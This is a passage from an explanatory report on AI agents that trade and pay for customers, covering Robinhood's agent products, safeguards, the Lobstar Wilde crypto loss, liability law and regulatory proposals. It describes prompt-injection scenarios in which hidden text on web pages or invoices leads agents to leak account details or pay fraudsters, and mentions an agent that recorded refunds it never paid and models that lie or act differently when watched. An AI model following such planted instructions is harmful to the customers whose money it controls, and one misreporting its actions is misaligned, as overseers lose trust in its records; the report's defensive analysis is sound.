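The September figure is the most reliable count because it appears in the company's own announcement. The Information reported the July figure, and Finder reported the later one. The chief executive, Vlad Tenev, gave the $250 million figure on an earnings call, which 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) gives in Chinese translation.

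Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's announcement says that agents *use its tools* that often, which would include every price check. The number can't refer to trades. If agents had made 30 million trades on a single day, the entire $1.6 billion would average only $53 per trade, and they had been trading for months.

Most of these accounts must be small, since the average is $1,250 if 200,000 customers share $250 million. Many may hold nothing, since a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seem to use their agents mainly for research. Other customers compare an agent's results with their own or have several agents compete.

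Running costs matter for accounts this small. Robinhood sells extra data for its in-app agents at $5 to $30 a month. A $10 monthly subscription would cost the average account nearly 10% of its value in a year, before any trading losses. Customers may also have to pay for the model, and that bill can exceed the account's balance.

### Which safeguards would have stopped older failures

The list of safeguards is long, but only a few of them refuse an order without anyone's help.

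| Safeguard | Type | What it would probably have caught | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Hard limit | Citigroup's $444 billion basket; the growth of Knight's positions | Many agents selling together |
| Limit on how much an agent trades at a time | Hard limit, if software outside the LLM enforces it | Citigroup's basket | Knight's many small orders |
| Card spending limit | Hard limit | A repeated purchase, once the total reached the limit | A wrong purchase below the limit |
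| Approval before a trade or purchase | Strict warning, which holds the order until the customer answers | Knight's surplus orders | A mistake the customer doesn't notice |
| Order preview | Warning to the agent | An obvious error, if the agent requests the preview and heeds it | An agent that skips it |
| Notification of a trade | Notice of what has happened | Nothing by itself | Anything that happens before the customer reads it |
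| Disconnecting the agent or deleting the card | Kill switch | Much of Knight's loss, if somebody had acted quickly | A loss that takes seconds |

The separate account is the strongest safeguard, because an agent that keeps buying will run out of cash, however faulty its reasoning. But an agent that keeps buying and selling can lose the money a little at a time. If each purchase and resale costs 0.1% of the remaining balance, a thousand of them would use up 63% of the account.

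The cap is also less certain for options than for shares. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Barring agents from orders that combine several options removes some of that risk.

According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can trade in only one account but can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's accounts. If a web page contains hidden instructions, the agent might follow them and pass those details to a stranger. The virtual card is stricter, because by default the agent cannot see the main card number or any other Robinhood account.

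None of the safeguards Robinhood lists checks for spoofing. The agent can place and cancel orders, which is most of what a spoofer needs. A small account limits the harm, since a customer with $1,250 can't post a buy order large enough to mislead many traders.

A cap on each account does little to limit what many agents do together. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the 1,500 agents that crashed the deeper market held $30,000 each, or $45 million in total. That is 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts, which suggests that such a crash in a large company's shares is unlikely for now. But 200 agents with a total of only $6 million crashed the thinner market in most runs, and a popular small stock could attract that much from agents.

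The kill switch stops an agent only if the customer uses it. Robinhood says it pauses trading but does not say whether it also cancels pending orders. The company's product descriptions do not mention an automatic stop after a set loss or an unusual burst of orders, the kind of control that worked best in the simulation.

### What an approval prompt can catch

By default, Robinhood's in-app agents need the customer's approval for each trade, but the customer can turn this setting off. Customers who use outside agents have had less protection. Robinhood said at launch that outside agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and Finder reports that approvals were still not available to every customer who used one.

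The customer can learn something new from these prompts because the mistake would be the agent's, whereas Citigroup's pop-up went to the person who had made the mistake. Ignoring the prompts is also safe, because if a faulty agent produced a thousand surplus orders, none would reach the market until the customer approved it.

An approval prompt can help a user catch a mistake only if it shows what the trade will do. The broker's software should calculate the amount and the effect on the account, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's error. Even with a good prompt, somebody who has approved 50 sensible trades will probably read the next one less carefully.

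Loops will make approvals harder to use. Robinhood advertises strategies that run overnight "while you sleep", but with approvals on, an order at 3 a.m. has to wait until the customer wakes up. Customers who want overnight trading will probably turn approvals off, and they won't be able to disconnect the agent while they are asleep. A hard limit on daily trades or losses would suit Loops better than approvals.

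### Lobstar Wilde: a small tip that became the whole balance

One of the best-documented losses by an LLM agent did not involve a broker. In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to reach $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

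An X user then asked for 4 SOL, Solana's currency, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send a little over $300 worth of its own token but sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens.

SolanaFloor and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) value the tokens at $441,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* values them at roughly $250,000. Both figures overstate the practical loss because they multiply the number of tokens by a price that few buyers would have paid. The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. The agent could hardly have got much more by selling quickly, and it had received the tokens for free.

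Reports also disagree about the cause. Finance Magnates says the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Pash later published a different explanation, which SolanaFloor summarises:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long.
2. The crash prevented the software from saving the agent's recent memory.
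3. After a restart, the agent still had its notes and personality files but no longer knew that it owned 52 million tokens.
4. It bought a small number of tokens to give away, then checked its balance.
5. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

Pash's explanation fits the facts better. If the agent had misplaced a decimal point, the amount it sent would have matched its entire holding only by coincidence, whereas an agent that mistook its balance for its purchase would send everything. Still, Pash is not a neutral witness, and the accident was good publicity. The token's price rose, and trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet back above $300,000 within days.

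Edge & Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* argues that it doesn't matter whether the accident was genuine, because the lack of a hard limit on transaction size was a real weakness either way. That is true of the weakness, but whether the accident was genuine does matter for judging how often agents make such mistakes, since a staged accident would be no evidence of that.

Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer. A public blockchain normally has no operator that could reverse a transfer, so the owner has to rely on the recipient being willing to return the funds.

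The separate wallet didn't cap the possible loss at the $50,000 Pash had put in. Its contents grew without another deposit, which increased the amount one error could lose. A limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked the transaction whatever balance the agent was using. As with Knight's router, the limit had to be enforced outside the system that could fail.

Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives rather than tell it what not to do. That advice may help when an agent has the wrong goal, but Lobstar Wilde was trying to give away about $300 and had incorrect information about its holdings.

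Detailed accounts of losses caused by shopping and payment agents are harder to find. The losses at Anthropic's office shop were small and part of an experiment. Regulators documented Knight's and Citigroup's failures because those firms had broken rules. A customer whose agent books the wrong flight has little reason to publish a report, and an agent's bad trade looks much like a person's. The shortage of reported losses is therefore weak evidence that these agents are safe.

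### What Robinhood's terms leave to the customer

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk" for orders the agent places, and every investment decision counts as the customer's own. Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions and says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. If a trade or payment looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve the dispute, but Robinhood does not promise a refund.

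The disclaimer made more sense in May, when customers chose an agent elsewhere and Robinhood only received its orders. In the in-app version, Robinhood selects the available models, supplies the market data and provides the screen where customers give instructions. Yet *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's page advertising these agents, carries the same disclaimer and still describes the product as a connection to "a third-party AI agent".

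Roberts reports that Robinhood does not regard hosting an agent as financial advice, and that it compares the agent's suggestions and actions to those of a friend or the internet. The comparison works for suggestions but is less convincing for actions, because a friend can't normally place an order in the customer's account.

In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at Husch Blackwell think it is unclear whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades is giving investment advice under US law. If it is, the investment adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. They also think it is unclear when a company that connects agents to the market becomes a broker. They expect the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

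The lawyers also think Robinhood's terms suggest that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. If the terms do mean that, they probably overstate what a contract can do. A contract can decide which party bears a loss, but it doesn't bind a prosecutor, who would still have to prove the intent that an offence such as spoofing requires.

The terms of use also cannot remove a broker's duties to the market. The Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders sent to an exchange, whether a person or software produced them, and a customer cannot waive it. But these checks mainly protect the market and the broker's finances. An order to put a whole $1,250 account into a failing company passes them because it is small, correctly priced and fully funded.

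A customer could try to claim against the AI provider, whose liability would depend on its own terms and on general law, not on Robinhood's terms. The customer would also have to show that the model was at fault, which is difficult when the instruction was as vague as "look for opportunities".

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Card customers have protections that investors lack, but these mainly cover theft and sellers who fail to deliver. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but a purchase is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. A customer who gives an agent a card has given it some authority, so the customer probably has to pay if the agent orders the wrong flight.

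The official commentary on US rules for debit cards and electronic bank transfers is more explicit. Consumers who give someone else the means to pay are liable even if that person spends more than they allowed, until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The commentary was written with people such as relatives and colleagues in mind, so a customer could argue that software is different. The bank could reasonably reply that the customer chose the software and could have set a lower limit.

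UK refund rights also depend on consent. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a bank or card issuer to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. A payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the provider. It is unclear whether switching on an agent counts as consent to everything it later buys. A customer might argue that an instruction to spend up to £30 did not authorise a £300 purchase, while the issuer would point out that the card was valid and had a higher limit.

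Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act can make a credit card lender share the seller's liability for items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misdescribed the goods. If the agent orders the wrong size and the seller delivers that size, the buyer has no claim under Section 75.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. If hidden text on a shopping site causes an agent to buy gift cards for a thief, the customer gains nothing, which supports a claim that the purchase was unauthorised. The card issuer could answer that the customer gave the agent the card and the seller saw a valid payment. *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026) listed responsibility for failed and fraudulent purchases among the problems still unsolved when Robinhood launched its card.

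The likely allocation at present is as follows.

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent makes a bad trade | Customer |
| The agent orders the wrong item and the seller delivers it | Customer, unless the seller accepts a return |
| The seller never delivers | Seller or card issuer, after a dispute |
| A thief uses a stolen card number without involving the agent | Card issuer or seller, apart from a small sum |
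| A thief tricks the agent into buying something | Unsettled |
| The agent sends crypto to a stranger | Owner, unless the stranger returns it |
| The broker's own software duplicates an order | Possibly the broker, since the agent did not decide to trade twice |

It is reasonable for customers to bear ordinary trading losses, because they choose how much to deposit and what to ask their agents to do. But they cannot see what other people's agents are doing. Robinhood receives the orders of every agent on its platform, so its software could detect several thousand of them selling the same stock within minutes. The company has little direct financial reason to slow them down, because trading firms and exchanges pay it for customers' orders and its terms leave the losses with the customers.

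## Proposals for stopping AI agents and assigning liability

Like Robinhood, many companies that handle agents' money could stop a bad transaction but wouldn't have to pay for it. Some recent proposals would make agents easier to stop, and others would change who pays.

### Copying controls from electronic trading

Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, proposed in May 2026 that companies adapt four trading controls to AI agents: pre-trade checks, automatic cut-offs, isolation and independent logs. None requires understanding how an agent reasons, which is an advantage with LLMs. For a small company that lets an agent pay its suppliers, the controls might work as follows.

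| Control | What it would do | Earlier case in which it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Separate software compares the amount and bank details with an approved list before money leaves | Citigroup's basket sale |
| Automatic cut-off | After £5,000 of payments in a day, software withdraws the agent's access until an employee restores it | Knight's router |
| Isolation | The agent has its own small account and cannot change the other controls | Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift |
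| Independent log | The payment system records every request and result, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own records | The simulated vending business that listed refunds it had not paid |

These controls should work well for trades and payments but less well for an agent's other actions, most of which have no fixed form. Every order has a size and a direction, which software can easily compare with a limit. An email promising a supplier a three-year contract has neither, though it could cost far more than any single payment.

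The FCA's 2025 review found that financial firms still struggle to control trading algorithms. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, recommends that firms approve an agent's risk limits the way they approve investment policies, and that the people who design the limits not trade under them. These measures might have caught the loose limits at Merrill Lynch and Citigroup.

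### Payment firms as an off switch

An agent may run on rented servers in several countries, so there may be no single machine to shut down. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton suggests cutting off the agent's money instead. Most payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies. These firms can see and refuse payments, and already do so to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. A regulator could also restore an agent's access to payments later if fears about it proved exaggerated.

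Denton lists five possible rules:

- registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents make payments
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments
- systems that flag unusual payments and refer them to someone
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

The limits look more promising than the flags, because faulty payments are probably rare. Suppose agents make 10 million payments a day and 100 of them are faulty. A detector that catches 99% of the faulty payments but also flags one in a thousand good ones would raise about 10,100 alarms a day, and only about one in a hundred would be a real problem. A limit of £100 per payment avoids these false alarms because applying it doesn't require judging whether a payment makes sense.

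Neither would catch a small mistake. Denton describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking for confirmation, which a bank would see as an ordinary grocery order.

Denton also claims that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. That seems too strong, since an agent can write code, send messages or break into computers without buying anything. Cutting off an agent's spending also works only if the payment firm can tell which payments come from the agent. An agent that uses its owner's ordinary card and password looks like the owner to the firm, and an agent that loses access to one account may be able to use another.

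Cryptocurrency weakens the cut-off further, because an agent can create a wallet without any company's permission. The remaining control depends on what the wallet holds. Stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, usually have an issuer that can freeze them.

| How the agent pays | Who could stop it |
|---|---|
| Virtual card | The card issuer or network, before the purchase |
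| Bank transfer | The bank, before the money leaves |
| Stablecoin from the agent's own wallet | The issuer, if it learns of the problem in time |
| Bitcoin or ether from the agent's own wallet | Normally nobody; an exchange can only refuse to convert the coins later |

Denton answers that most of the economy still runs on ordinary money, so regulators can watch the exchanges where people convert it to and from crypto. Denton also expects decentralised networks to develop a few dominant firms of their own. Both points are reasonable, but exchanges control only money entering or leaving crypto. Lobstar Wilde never had to buy its 52 million tokens, because strangers gave them to it. If companies that rent out computers began to accept stablecoins and pay their own bills with them, an agent could earn and spend for months without involving a bank. Strict rules for cards might encourage this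 by making crypto the easier choice.

### Guardrails for a whole market

Stopping one agent does little when thousands react the same way. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in the speech *Agents of change* whether regulators can observe and contain the combined behaviour of AI systems, as well as whether each firm uses its own models properly. Breeden suggested studying market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Project Logos, the Bank's joint simulation, could help test them.

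Exchanges can already halt trading for everyone, and a new option would be to halt only AI agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, such a freeze worked better than the existing price bands. To do this in a real market, an exchange would need every agent's orders to be labeled. European and UK firms must already know which algorithm is behind each order, which would help, but it would be hard to define which orders need the label. If an LLM picks a stock each morning and an ordinary program buys it during the day, it isn't clear whether the orders come from an agent.

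Halting only AI agents could also backfire once they made up a large part of the market, because owners who expected a halt might sell early, as investors did in China in 2016.

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. For a program that maximises a number, this might mean subtracting a penalty:

score = profit − *w* × harm to other investors

Suppose selling at once would save the owner $50 but add $400 to other people's losses. If *w* is 0.1, the penalty is $40, which is less than the $50 saved, so the program sells, but if *w* is 0.2, the penalty is $80 and it waits.

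The idea addresses the cause of the problem, which is that each owner now ignores the harm to everyone else. But it's hard to see how it would work unless owners were forced to adopt it. The owner gives up $50 and gets back almost none of the $400, so any owner who is free to set *w* will set it to zero. Somebody also has to measure the harm before the trade. As Byrd's spoofing experiment showed, a penalty discourages only the harm that somebody can detect. An LLM agent may not have a formula to change. Its owner could tell it in words to consider market stability, but in the pricing experiments the effects of such wording were hard to predict.

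### Approval and responsibility

Breeden thought relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. Robinhood's figures support this, since its agents used their tools about 200 times a day for each customer who had an agent. At ten seconds each, approving every use would take a customer 33 minutes a day. Approving only trades, or only payments above a certain size, is still practical.

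A person can be responsible for an agent without approving everything it does. According to now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Chinese-language report on the speech, Breeden said that a human must be responsible for AI models, which she compared to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had set out a strict version of this in 2024. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports Hall's view that trading algorithms need internal stop limits as well as human oversight with a kill switch, and that "the buck stops with the manager". If a manager chooses a highly complex system over a simpler one, Hall would hold the manager responsible for any harm caused by the difference between them. This removes the excuse that nobody could have understood the system. The rule works less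 well for ordinary customers, who may have no simpler version to compare with and no training in testing one.

UK regulators can already apply Hall's principle inside financial firms through the senior managers regime, which makes named executives accountable for particular parts of the business. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will use this regime for AI agents, together with its consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. Neither rule applies to AI companies that are not regulated financial firms.

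### What regulators have done

The UK has been the most active, though mostly through surveys, guidance and research. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of those that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Only 22% reported "conditional autonomy" and 2% broad autonomy, so there is still time to design controls before agents run important parts of the system. However, the survey did not cover agents that customers themselves use to deal with these firms.

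Those outside agents are the FCA's newest concern. In November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A company may need FCA authorisation to launch one, and a product that begins as a source of information may need it later as its functions grow. Authorisation usually gives customers a right to complain and seek compensation. Research for the FCA's *The Mills Review* found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but that few people realise the formal routes to redress won't apply.

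At its November meeting, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It judged that the critical third parties regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on, would only partly address the risks of the most advanced AI. One reason may be that rules on resilience help to keep a service running, but a model that runs perfectly can still give thousands of agents the same bad answer. The government had also been slow to use the regime's powers. In April, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that they were "sitting unused", as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports.

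Hall returned to the subject that month, warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of standing offers to buy and sell, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, called in June for safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Its 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incidents. They aren't law, so their effect depends on national regulators.

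In the United States, FINRA warns brokers in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and suggests that firms track and restrict what agents do. House Democrats, who are in the minority, wrote to the SEC's chair about AI agents in June 2026, but the agency doesn't have to act on their letter.

Members of the House announced a broader bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. According to ABI Research's *License to Kill*, it concerns developers' ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain AI systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The bill is poorly suited to most financial failures. Knight's loss nearly destroyed the firm but was not a national catastrophe. Shutting down a popular model would also stop every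 agent that depends on it, including agents managing positions that people would then have to manage by hand.

### Limits that travel with the payment

Denton's cut-off and the FCA's expectations both depend on knowing who sent an agent and what it was allowed to do. The Mills Review recommends a separate, checkable identity for each agent, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and says consumers should be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". A signed payment mandate is one way to do this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, works roughly as follows when the user isn't present for the purchase:

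1. The user asks for running shoes in size 9, for no more than £80, by Friday. Software turns this into a structured record, and the user's device signs it with a secret key.
2. The agent finds a pair for £72, and the shop signs a record of the exact shoes and price.
3. The agent accepts the offer because it falls within the user's signed terms.
4. The card issuer receives a record indicating that an agent made the purchase and that the user was not present.

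If the user is present, they sign the shop's record themselves. In either case, if a faulty or hijacked agent changed £80 to £800, the record would no longer match the signature, and anyone with the user's public key could tell. Software at the shop or the issuer could then refuse the payment, so the mandate would act as a hard limit enforced outside the agent. The mandate can also be more precise than a card limit, which restricts the amount spent but not what the agent buys.

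In a dispute, a valid mandate is good evidence that somebody with the user's device approved its exact terms, and of whether the purchase matched them. It can't prove that the user understood the terms or that the software translated the request correctly. If the user said "size 9" and meant a US size, the signature on a mandate for a UK size 9 is still valid. The mandate also doesn't show why the agent chose a bad pair of shoes for £79 when a better pair cost £50.

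The wording of a mandate could decide who bears a loss from fraud. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. If the owner had signed a mandate to "pay routine invoices below £1,000", the bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment. If the mandate said "pay existing suppliers at their verified bank details", the payment would have broken its terms and the bank should have refused it. Most people would probably accept the app's default wording, so the company that writes it has a lot of influence over who bears the loss.

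UK law doesn't clearly resolve this case. Payment Expert (2026) notes that existing provisions for standing payment authorities only partly fit an autonomous agent. Britain also has a refund scheme for people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment themselves. But RUSI points out that the rules define such a scam as one that manipulates or deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only the software. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment law should adapt.

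A mandate also has to set a total, and someone has to add up the payments. Otherwise, an agent with permission to spend up to £80 could spend £800 in ten purchases. If it uses two cards, each issuer sees only the payments made on its own card. Shops and issuers also have to check a current list of cancellations, because the signature on a mandate remains valid after the user cancels it. Breeden listed consent for multiple transactions among the unsettled issues and warned that AI firms and payment systems might develop incompatible protocols.

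### Who could prevent the harm, and who could pay

According to Denton, legal scholars have considered placing responsibility on an agent's user, its developer or the platform that hosts it. Two useful questions for comparing these options are who could have prevented the harm most cheaply and whether that party could afford to pay for the damage.

| Who pays | What they could have prevented | Could they pay? |
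|---|---|---|
| User | Vague instructions, loose limits, too large a deposit | Small losses, but not serious harm to others |
| Developer | Faults that testing would reveal | Large companies could; the maker of a free model might not |
| Broker or payment firm | Duplicates, payments outside a limit, many agents making the same trade | Usually, because regulators require most of them to hold capital |
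| Whoever runs the agent, whether or not they were careless | Anything within that person's or firm's control | Only if they are wealthy or insured |
| Insurer, under compulsory cover | Nothing directly, but it can insist on hard limits | Yes, unless many agents fail together |

Robinhood's terms assign nearly all liability to the user, which gives the developer and the broker little reason to fix faults that the user can't see.

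Developers could find many of those faults, but making them liable for losses in general would invite abuse. A customer could tell an agent to take large risks, keep any winnings and blame the model for any losses. A court would also struggle to tell whether a defective model or bad luck caused a loss. The European Union's new product liability directive, which will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes purely financial losses, so it won't compensate someone whose agent lost money.

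A broker or payment firm is usually the last party able to refuse a transaction. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the fraudster's bank split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud. But a firm liable for every mistake an agent makes may block agents altogether. Business Quarter reports that some institutions already restrict outside software's access to customers' accounts. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned customers about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer", according to RUSI.

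A narrower rule might avoid most of these problems. The firm would have to refund any payment outside the limits the customer had signed, because its software could easily have checked the payment against them. The customer would bear the loss from an honest mistake inside the limits. Liability for fraud inside the limits is harder to assign, but splitting the loss between the banks would at least make the bank that gave the fraudster an account cover part of it.

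Strict liability doesn't require the injured party to prove carelessness or intent, so it would cover cases that intent rules miss, where a program learns to spoof on its own. It suits a payment to the wrong person, where the loss is clear, much better than harm from price movements. If a runaway agent pushes a share from $20 to $21, a buyer pays $1 too much, but the seller receives $1 extra. Making the agent's owner compensate every buyer, while every seller kept the gain, would charge the owner far more than the net harm and might discourage honest trading.

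Any of these rules fails if the person liable has no money. Somebody with $1,250 in an agent's account has little reason to worry about causing $1 million of damage, because they could never pay it. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer could require a transfer limit before offering cover, much as some insurers require locks or alarms. But insurers have little experience with this risk to help them price it, and the losses may not be independent.

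If an insurer covers 10,000 agents for $1,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year, the insurer can expect to pay an average of $100,000 a year. If the failures are unrelated, it will very rarely pay more than $130,000 in a year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, which strikes once in a hundred years on average, it will pay $10 million in the year the flaw strikes. An insurer that holds only enough money for an ordinary year would go bankrupt that year, when all its customers had claims.

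Capital requirements for brokers could cover part of that risk. Setting them lower for agent accounts with hard limits would reward the firms that install those limits. But the requirements would make small accounts more expensive to offer, and the regulator would have to choose a figure with almost no record of past losses.
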